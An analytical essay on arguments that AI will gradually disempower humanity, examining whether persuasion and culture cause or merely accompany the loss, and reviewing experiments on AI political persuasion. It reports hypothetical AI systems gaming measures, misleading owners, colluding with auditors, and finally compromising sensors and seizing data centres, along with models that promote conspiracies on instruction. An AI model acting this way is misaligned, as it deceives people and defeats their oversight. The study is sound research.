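# Communication and Culture in Arguments That AI Will Gradually Disempower Humanity

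## The three accounts and the question asked of them

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and eventually irreversible loss of people's ability to influence outcomes or command resources, without a coordinated takeover by AI systems. Companies, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions to AI a piece at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take them back. Most writing on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently wrecks humanity's prospects) has described something more abrupt, in which a very capable system hides its aims for a while and then seizes control, or somebody uses AI to build a terrible weapon.

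Three well-known texts argue that AI will gradually disempower humanity: a forum post from 2019, another from 2021 and a paper from 2025. In each of them, AI systems spend part of their time talking to people. They persuade voters, advise investors, publish news and make art. This communication might cause the damage, or it might be a side effect of damage that economic competition does on its own. Which one is true affects what people should do about it. Honest AI advisers and a healthy press would be a strong defence against manipulation, but a weaker one against a process that people could understand and still fail to stop.

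### Three accounts of a slow loss

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, it is easy to measure whether an advertisement persuaded someone but hard to measure whether it helped them work out what is true. Machine learning favours measurable goals because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Corporations pursue profit, police forces pursue low complaint figures, and over time these figures stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. Human reasoning has less and less influence over society's direction. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and contrasts it with the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the whimper story, people do get richer for a while,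 well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when most of them agree that something is. If AI capabilities rise fast enough, though, Christiano expects something closer to the stereotype. Influence-seeking systems (systems whose behaviour tends to expand their own power or reach, whatever their official task) belong to Part II of the post, "going out with a bang", although readers sometimes attribute them to the whimper story.

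Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells one story several times. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, then software that does their engineering, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. For some time this looks wonderful, because goods are very cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Meanwhile, boards and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that human survival is not among the companies' objectives, their facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The web then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

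Critch deliberately varies the details between versions. Either management or engineering is automated first, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going whoever carries out each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and his everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. Unlike in the takeover picture, no single person or machine causes the outcome, so aligning or switching off any one of them may not prevent it. Slowness is less important to him, and one version gets from the launch of a digital currency to self-multiplying factories in little more than a year.

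In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a general argument that does not follow a single storyline. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and the systems cannot run without people and so have to keep them reasonably content (implicit alignment). AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both. The lay summary of *Position* gives the example of a state that lives on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needs. Losses in one area also spread to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. All this can happen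 without any AI system seeking power or conspiring with other systems, as long as decision-makers who keep people involved lose out to those who do not. Of the three accounts, only this one treats culture as a system in its own right, alongside the economy and the state.

Christiano posted his piece on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019, and Critch posted his there on 31 March 2021. Critch later returned to the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI. Its first category covers technology built by a diffuse collection of creators, none of whom is uniquely accountable for it. Kulveit and colleagues quote the story from *TASRA*. Their own paper came out as a preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January 2025 and, under a new title, as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.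 Two of the three accounts are stories with commentary, and one is an argument. None reports an experiment, so evidence for the individual steps has to come from elsewhere.

The three accounts still share premises that a critic could attack before considering communication. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and several later writers, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

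### What people would lose

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence and cannot get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores these two conditions separately, with one score for how much effective influence people have in a given state of the world and another for how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. A society could score badly on the first and still have realistic ways of recovering. The paper also points out that formal authority can outlast effective influence. People might stay numerous and prosperous and keep their offices and titles, but decide nothing important.

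In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than today, but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or understand what governs them. The whimper story describes the relative form in its prosperous years. The production web moves from the relative form to the absolute one when the companies no longer need to keep people happy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes up substantial resources. Someone could accept the argument for the relative form but reject it for the absolute one, and an argument about culture might well be much more relevant to one than to the other.

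Other writers use "disempowerment" more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Adam Bales, who includes outright AI takeover. He distinguishes between AI systems that dominate people, those that leave people unable to get what they want, and those that simply play the key role in settling the future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead studies individual users of language models. What it calls situational disempowerment concerns whether a person perceives reality accurately and acts on their own values. A person can do both and still live in a society that takes no account of them. But individual and societal disempowerment may be connected. Teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with unassisted people before fully autonomous AI does. If the people in the winning teams have let their own judgment slip, economically and culturally important work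 could drift away from human values at that early stage.

### Why aligned systems could still make a badly aligned society

Intent alignment describes a single AI system that is trying to do what its user or owner wants. Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and repeated it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive, so an aligned system can make mistakes. In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, but it is still aligned because it was trying to get what that person wanted.

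Societal alignment is the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state gives people what they want. A society full of intent-aligned systems could still have little of it, because the systems serve particular users, and users have conflicting aims. For example, a system that manipulates voters on behalf of a campaign may be perfectly aligned with the campaign.

Competition can produce the same result even when nobody wishes anyone harm. Critch describes a company whose automated chief executive does what the board wants and consults it regularly. The consultations slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but none of them can arrange it.

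Christiano presents his story as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Critch, however, expects trouble even when each system serves its owner fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) challenges this view, asking why the people in control of aligned systems would let competition ruin them when truthful, superhumanly capable assistants could tell them where they were heading.

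### Four parts that communication can play

"Communication" needs a boundary here. Critch's companies negotiate with one another, which is communication in the ordinary sense, but a story without it would be a story without trade and would collapse for an uninteresting reason. What matters is communication that reaches people: persuasion, news, lobbying, public relations and advice, together with culture, meaning the ideas, practices, beliefs and values that people pick up from one another and, increasingly, from machines. In an argument for gradual disempowerment it could do any of the following:

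- It could cause the loss. Suppose an electorate keeps every legal power it has today, and persuasive AI systems settle how it votes. Nothing has taken the power away from outside. Control has passed to whatever shapes the votes.
- It could stop people from noticing, or from organizing against, a loss that has some other cause. Automation might be draining workers of their bargaining power while reassuring news keeps them from striking in the years when a strike would still work.
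- It could speed the loss up. A lobbying campaign might get a safeguard repealed five years before competition between countries would have led to its repeal anyway.
- It could be merely one of the things lost. People who have already lost their economic and political weight might also find that machines now write nearly all the songs. That would be a real loss, but it would not explain the earlier ones.

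One message can play several of these roles, or one early and another later. Causing a loss of control and preventing resistance to it are the hardest to tell apart, because honest communication would have prevented the loss in both cases. In the second case, though, something else was already taking control away from people. Preventing resistance also matters only if resistance could have succeeded. That depends on how much power people had, which has to be argued separately from how persuasive the machines are.

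### The removal test

One way to find out which part communication plays is to take it out of the argument and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

Suppose a company's factory releases solvent into a river while the company runs advertisements about how clean the river is. Someone predicts that in ten years the town downstream will have no safe drinking water. Without the advertisements, the solvent would still flow, and whether the prediction held would depend on the residents. If the council could revoke the factory's permit, and voters would insist on it once they knew about the solvent, the prediction would fail, because the advertisements had been preventing a response that would have worked. If half the town worked at the factory and would keep it open even if they knew about the solvent, the prediction would still hold.

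Small changes to the example give the other cases. If the advertisements also raise sales, and so output, then advertising speeds up the damage, and the water goes bad in ten years instead of fifteen. If the town's fishing festival ends when the fish die, the festival is one of the things lost, since the water would be just as bad if the festival had never existed. If the factory is clean but the advertising persuades residents to sell the town's water rights, which they would otherwise have kept, then advertising is the cause, because nothing else would have brought about the loss.

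The result of the test depends on what replaces the missing step. A town that sees no advertisements may still know nothing about the solvent, whereas a town with a good newspaper knows a lot, and an argument could hold in the first town but fail in the second. The conclusion also has to stay fixed. "The town will have no safe water" and "the town will have less say over its river" are different predictions, and removing the same step can undermine one without affecting the other.

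The answer will also often be a matter of degree. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on a related topic, Christiano said that almost everything he listed could be removed and some risk would remain, because each factor made the situation only a little worse. For an argument like this, the test is useful for showing how much slower, milder or less likely the outcome becomes.

The most serious difficulty is redundancy. Suppose the company also donates to the council's election campaigns, and that either the donations or the advertisements would be enough to keep the council from acting. Removing only one of them would change nothing, so someone who tested each separately would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both would have saved the river. This mistake is especially easy to make with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they describe the economy,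 culture and the state as pushing one another in the same direction, so each can look dispensable when considered alone.

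## Persuasion and weakening human reasoning in the slow-failure story

Persuasion runs all the way through Christiano's whimper story, which makes it a good place to start applying the removal test. Christiano tells the story in Part I of *What failure looks like*. It is short and informal, but it contains an argument with five premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, and badly for goals that they can't.
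2. Machine learning makes this difference much larger.
3. At present, people steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want.
4. Their reasoning will gradually lose out to reasoning that trial and error has sharpened, including systematic persuasion.
5. People will repair the damage for a while, but the repair work will become too complex for them, and they will end up using trial and error for that too, with some other measurable goal.

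If all five hold, people eventually lose any real ability to influence where society is heading. None of the five requires an AI system that seeks power.

### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever would persuade him. Either way, the campaign finds out fairly soon whether it succeeded, and it doesn't need to know why a message worked.

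Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The friend has no quick way to check whether the help was any good. If Alice wins, her policies will take years to take effect, many other things will change in the meantime, and nobody will see what her opponent would have done. Bob could rate the conversation afterwards, but his rating might only reflect that he felt less uncertain. Christiano lists making someone feel less uncertain as another easy goal, in contrast to increasing their knowledge. The friend can still learn from data, but has to understand the subject well enough to interpret them.

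Other pairs on Christiano's list have little to do with speech. For example, it is easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Persuasion is an unusually clear case of the same problem, and it doesn't have to involve lying. Trial and error will settle on whichever messages win more votes, whether they are true or false.

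The contrast is probably too sharp, because people can measure some kinds of help with reasoning. They can check whether a forecast came true, and anyone with the skill can check a calculation. One critic of the post pointed out that Google optimizes search mainly for things it can easily measure, yet search still gives people much better access to information than they had before.

The same critic's more serious objection was that misleading a whole population for years would take general reasoning and long-term planning, and a system capable of that should also be able to follow a vague instruction such as "help Bob decide". Christiano replied that the developers are the ones working by trial and error. The system may understand what it is doing, but the developers don't, so they can only choose between systems by their results, and for some goals they have no usable results. He accepted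 that a system trained on measurable tasks might pursue the unmeasurable goal anyway, and he regards this as an open empirical question.

Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much careful evaluation would help. Training requires many measurements, so each one can use only limited resources, but developers can run more intensive checks when they decide whether to keep a system in service. The critic argued that a system would not game checks it had never trained on. Christiano thought developers would design training so that systems also did well on the intensive checks, which would leave little difference between the two kinds of measurement.

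Current models provide some evidence for the pessimistic view. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that much of their behaviour resembles trying to appear successful at tasks. It attributes this to a jumble of motivations that performed well in training rather than to intentional sabotage. Making work look finished is very different from misleading an electorate, but it is the kind of gap between measure and goal that Christiano predicted. Developers have strong commercial reasons to close that gap.

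### Four measures that stop working

The first of Christiano's four examples is corporate profit. He expects companies eventually to make most of their profit through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Only part of this is persuasion, since theft can succeed even when the victims know what is happening.

The owners of these companies sometimes try to use their profits to affect the world, but they end up having no real impact, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking otherwise. The deception seems essential, because an honest adviser would tell them that their money was achieving nothing. But knowing this might not help them much. In an interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano described a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that they have no effect. This person can't find out what is happening on the ground or whom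 to hold accountable. Nobody in this example offers the rich person false reassurance, yet he or she is about as powerless as the deceived owners.

In the story, police forces eventually keep complaints down and people's reported sense of security up by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, discusses a partial precedent in CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke thinks that it made cities much safer at first, but it also led to widespread under-reporting. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The officers altered records that other people relied on, so they didn't have to argue anyone into a false belief.

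The misreporting at CompStat did come to light. Clarke worries that people would find it harder to catch machine learning systems interfering with a measurement, because it is hard to see how such systems work. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in a comment on Clarke's post. He considers these systems much easier to inspect than human minds, so he thinks replacing individual officials with them shouldn't make much difference, although replacing a whole institution with a single system might.

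The last measure is whether legislation seems to address real problems. Christiano expects that the most effective way to make it seem so will eventually be to undermine people's ability to perceive problems, while giving them increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going. The critic who mentioned Google found this hard to reconcile with politics today, arguing that voters barely look at legislation and that politicians ignore much of what economists tell them about raising GDP, even though GDP is about as measurable as a goal can be. Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming any increase in competitive pressure. He expects people and organizations with measurable goals to get better at reaching them, and so to control a growing share of resources.

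### Whether human reasoning would fall behind

Christiano describes the decline of human reasoning in two ways. The broader claim is that human reasoning becomes weak compared with any reasoning improved by trial and error, whether it produces speeches or factory designs. The narrower claim is that human reasoning can no longer compete with systematic manipulation and deception. Only the narrower claim is about communication, and experiments on AI persuasion bear directly on it. The broader claim could still be true even if AI systems turned out to be mediocre at changing people's minds.

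A reader of the 2019 post objected that AI would also strengthen human reasoning. The reader thought people would so naturally use more capable AI systems to think better that the problem might be solved by default. Christiano has since agreed, in reply to a similar objection, that AI could improve people's ability to steer the future in many ways, but his concern is with relative influence. Suppose an AI assistant makes Bob twice as good at judging candidates, while campaigns become ten times as good at influencing him. Bob would reason better than before but have less control over his vote.

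This reply is weaker if Bob's assistant is as capable as the campaign's system and is really trying to help him, because he could then ask it what each message was designed to do. Whether people will have such assistants depends partly on whether developers can train AI to help people as effectively as they can train it to persuade them, which was the original question about Bob.

People might also notice that a measure has stopped working and replace it. Christiano expects them to manage this for some time by improving measures and restricting particular abuses. But as society becomes more complex, finding the right fix becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people return to trial and error. For instance, a police regulator might ask an AI system to redesign the complaints procedure, then judge the new procedure by how satisfied complainants say they are.

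There are reasons to doubt that repair would fail. YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximizing clicks, and the company has already changed it to learn from human feedback. This is encouraging, although a system can also learn to maximize feedback. Christiano also predicts that millions of systems with simple goals will collectively oppose any large-scale repair, and his critic asked why they wouldn't mostly cancel each other out. Christiano's point about resources explains why measurable goals would spread, but not why the systems pursuing them would push in the same direction. They might do so because, as Clarke suggests, a serious reform would lower many systems' scores in the short term. If people switched off the systems that had been raising the reported sense of security, for example, that figure would fall. Different systems could therefore resist the same reform without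 coordinating.

### From persuasion to the supply of evidence

In 2021, prompted by Critch's post on the production web, Christiano published a second, much more detailed story. He classed it as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the AI systems pursue a natural extension of the goal they were trained on, but that goal was wrong. The goal is for things to look good to people, even when people examine them later. Christiano didn't offer the story as his best forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

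In the story, machine learning systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons, and soon people can judge this work only by its results. Early on, some of the systems fail in embarrassing ways. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it brought in no revenue. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from the city look fine.

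People respond sensibly by penalizing systems for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. These measures work for a long time, but people understand less and less of what they are protecting. Chief executives can talk as if they understood their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. In some fields, regulators adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists push. In other fields, people work around unchanged rules, or corruption becomes endemic.

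Watchdog systems warn people about dangerous developments, and at first the warnings lead to real changes. Later, people can no longer tell true alarms from false ones. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't work out what they are for.

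Finally, the machines compromise the sensors, seize data centres and replace the records with good news that will go on forever. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene. This is a takeover by force, so the story as a whole isn't one of gradual disempowerment, although the long loss of understanding before it is gradual.

Mass persuasion plays almost no part in that loss. When a reader asked Christiano why AI-powered propaganda hadn't driven everyone in the story insane, he answered that the AI systems were still aligned enough to defend people against it, and that most people never encountered it. People in the story are also better educated than people today, with powerful AI tutors to explain the world to them. They lose control anyway, because their understanding improves slowly while the automated economy changes very fast, and because they depend on machines for their evidence.

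In the 2019 story, a campaign tries to influence Bob's choice. In the 2021 story, he could weigh up the candidates carefully, with nobody interfering with his judgment, and still choose wrongly because he can't independently check the crime figures, audits and pictures he relies on. Training in spotting manipulation wouldn't help him much. He would need evidence that didn't depend on the systems he was trying to assess.

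For most of the story, the good news also seems to be true. People are healthy, safe and increasingly rich, and forecasts of visible disasters are good enough to prevent them. But people have no way to find out whether this will last. Deliberate falsification becomes decisive only near the end, long after people have lost the ability to understand or redirect what is going on.

### Taking the premises out

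If helping Bob were as easy to measure as persuading him, developers could train systems to help him, and most of the whimper story would no longer apply. The kind of competition Critch describes could still cause trouble, but that is a separate argument. If machine learning did not increase the advantage of measurable goals, people would still have roughly the bias they have now, towards flattering statistics and effective lobbying. That bias does harm, but it hasn't yet made people lose control of their future.

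How much AI would take away from people also depends on how much they steer society today. If they don't steer it very much, the future Christiano describes could still come about, but they would have lost less. If people could keep repairing the damage, there might be a great deal of manipulation without permanent loss, and the conclusion would fail.

Removing manipulation from the story has a smaller effect. When Filan asked why people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems, Christiano gave two reasons. There might be nobody else who could do the work comparably well, so people could opt out only by solving a difficult coordination problem. They might also be unsure whether things were going well until the systems had become powerful enough to stop them from changing course. The lack of an alternative doesn't depend on deception, and people could be unsure without being deceived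 if the world had become too complicated to assess.

Clarke examines the same problem in more detail and gives five reasons why people might not reverse course:

- Companies and governments that gave up AI on their own would fall behind in the short term.
- Influential people who benefited from the systems would lobby against restrictions.
- Observers would sincerely disagree about whether anything was wrong, since all the clear, measurable indicators would be improving.
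- Society would come to depend on the systems, and people would stop learning the skills needed to replace them.
- The systems themselves might oppose reform, by manipulating people or in more direct ways.

Competition, honest disagreement and dependency can all operate without manipulation, though misinformation would make the disagreement worse. Lobbying is communication, but it only has to reach a few officials, and political donations might achieve the same thing. To show how strong dependency can be, Clarke imagines researchers discovering that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would probably look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but society would be very unlikely to give up electricity.

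Clarke's historical examples suggest that groups can lose control in this way, but they don't isolate the role of deception well. The closest parallel is the colonization of New Zealand, where Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769 and had lost much of their control over the country's future by 1872. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but Māori as a whole were losing their position. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements about how they would use land they had bought, and resorted to confiscation and war. Nobody knows how much Māori would have kept if the British had been honest throughout. The British also had aims of their own, which makes the case less relevant to AI systems that have no interest in power.

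The spread of farming is a clearer example, though a more disputed one, and it can be explained without persuasion. Clarke cites evidence that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which gave farming communities military and political power over their neighbours. After some generations, farmers had too many people to feed, and probably too few of the old skills, to go back to hunting and gathering.

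A critic has argued that none of Clarke's five mechanisms would plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe unless the AI systems were also seeking power. This objection seems stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment. Clarke considers outcomes ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, and thinks Christiano probably had in mind an outcome in between, where people live better than they do now but human values are only one of many influences on the future. Complexity and dependency could plausibly produce that outcome without any manipulation, but they don't by themselves explain why people would lose their food supply or their lives.

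Competition between states makes it harder to turn back. In the whimper story, some states slow down and rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In the 2021 story, people could at one point shut the new factories down, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. Its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and its rival didn't. These forecasts discourage people from stopping, as propaganda might, but through accurate information.

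It is uncertain how much pressure competition would create. One critic expects military advantage to come from a few pivotal technologies, which a country could develop without transforming its whole society. The critic also expects that many people would want to slow down if change became bewildering. A reader of the 2021 story suggested that AI negotiators could help countries agree to stop development until people understood it better. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure he had described.

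Such an agreement would work only if each state could tell whether the others were keeping to it. In the 2021 story, states sign treaties to prevent some of the worst offences, but people can't tell what the treaties really do. They believe the treaties work because nobody seems to be dying. Another reader asked how people could know even whether anyone was dying, since they already rely so much on news sources to learn what is happening in the rest of the world.

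## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Christiano assumes in his whimper story that persuasion refined by trial and error will overcome people's own judgement. Researchers have now tested parts of this assumption on more than 100,000 people, most of them paid survey participants. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat for about ten minutes with an AI system instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. The researchers then compare them with a control group that usually chats with an AI about something unrelated.

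### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nineteen language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and the versions of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A month after people's conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained.

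Americans' views of their presidential candidates were harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) describe experiments they ran before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots moved people by 2.3 points in one direction and almost 4 in the other, which was seldom enough to change how someone planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. About a third of the effect remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The American shift was still larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In Poland, the chatbots moved voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10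 points. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that a real campaign might have different effects.

Until recently it was unclear whether AI could change people's minds better than a skilled human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points. Ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

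In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

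Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to affect an outcome without changing many people's opinions.

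### What makes a model persuasive

Christiano imagined a campaign that builds a predictive model of Bob and searches for whatever would persuade him. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built something similar. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The persuading system then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. They compared this method with other ways of making AI more persuasive:

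| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with the predictor (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
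| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.4 |

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o probably comes from post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. Using the predictor to choose replies made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's best system. The same method added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained heavily. These results are some evidence for Christiano's view that trial and error improves persuasion, but the improvement so far is modest.

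Information about Bob in particular hardly made the AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the results of the much larger experiments in the table.

The most successful approach was to give people many facts, or at least statements that looked like facts. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. Some techniques that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

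The contest with the debaters is stronger evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues changed the AI's speed directly. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When they held it to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes.

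### What happens to the truth

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When every setting was chosen for maximum persuasion, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

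In the contest with the debaters, listeners were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference was not significant. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. People the AI had just misled also trusted AI more than before.

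Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at about 11. The remaining increase shows that a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theory when told to, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth therefore depends a great deal on the models developers build and what they let customers do with them.

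AI persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. Earlier experiments had found that dialogues with AI greatly weakened people's existing beliefs in conspiracy theories. To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature of the dialogues at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, and even when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. It shrank substantially only when the AI could not use factual evidence and arguments.

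These dialogues can also help while a story is still developing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about these events more than reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else. Only some of the analyses found that talking to the AI also made people less likely to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

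Debunking is a partial counterexample to Christiano's claim that it is much easier to train AI to persuade Bob than to help him. The AI used the same skill to mislead one group of people and correct another, and the researchers could measure both effects within minutes. But they could do so because fact-checkers had good evidence about whether the government controls people with chemtrails. There is no comparable way to check whether Alice's policies will lead to the society Bob wants.

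### Influence that people don't notice or don't mind

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence their views with less warning than someone who openly argues with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

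Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same with 2,582 people. The experiments, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. That would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effect of a persuasive conversation. Most participants were unaware of the slant. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning them about it, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

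In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. The results may differ because those corrections addressed particular claims. A slanted suggestion can influence someone without making a claim that a fact-checker could rebut.

The researchers had deliberately slanted these assistants. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, instead looks for harmful influence in ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

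- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant might give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

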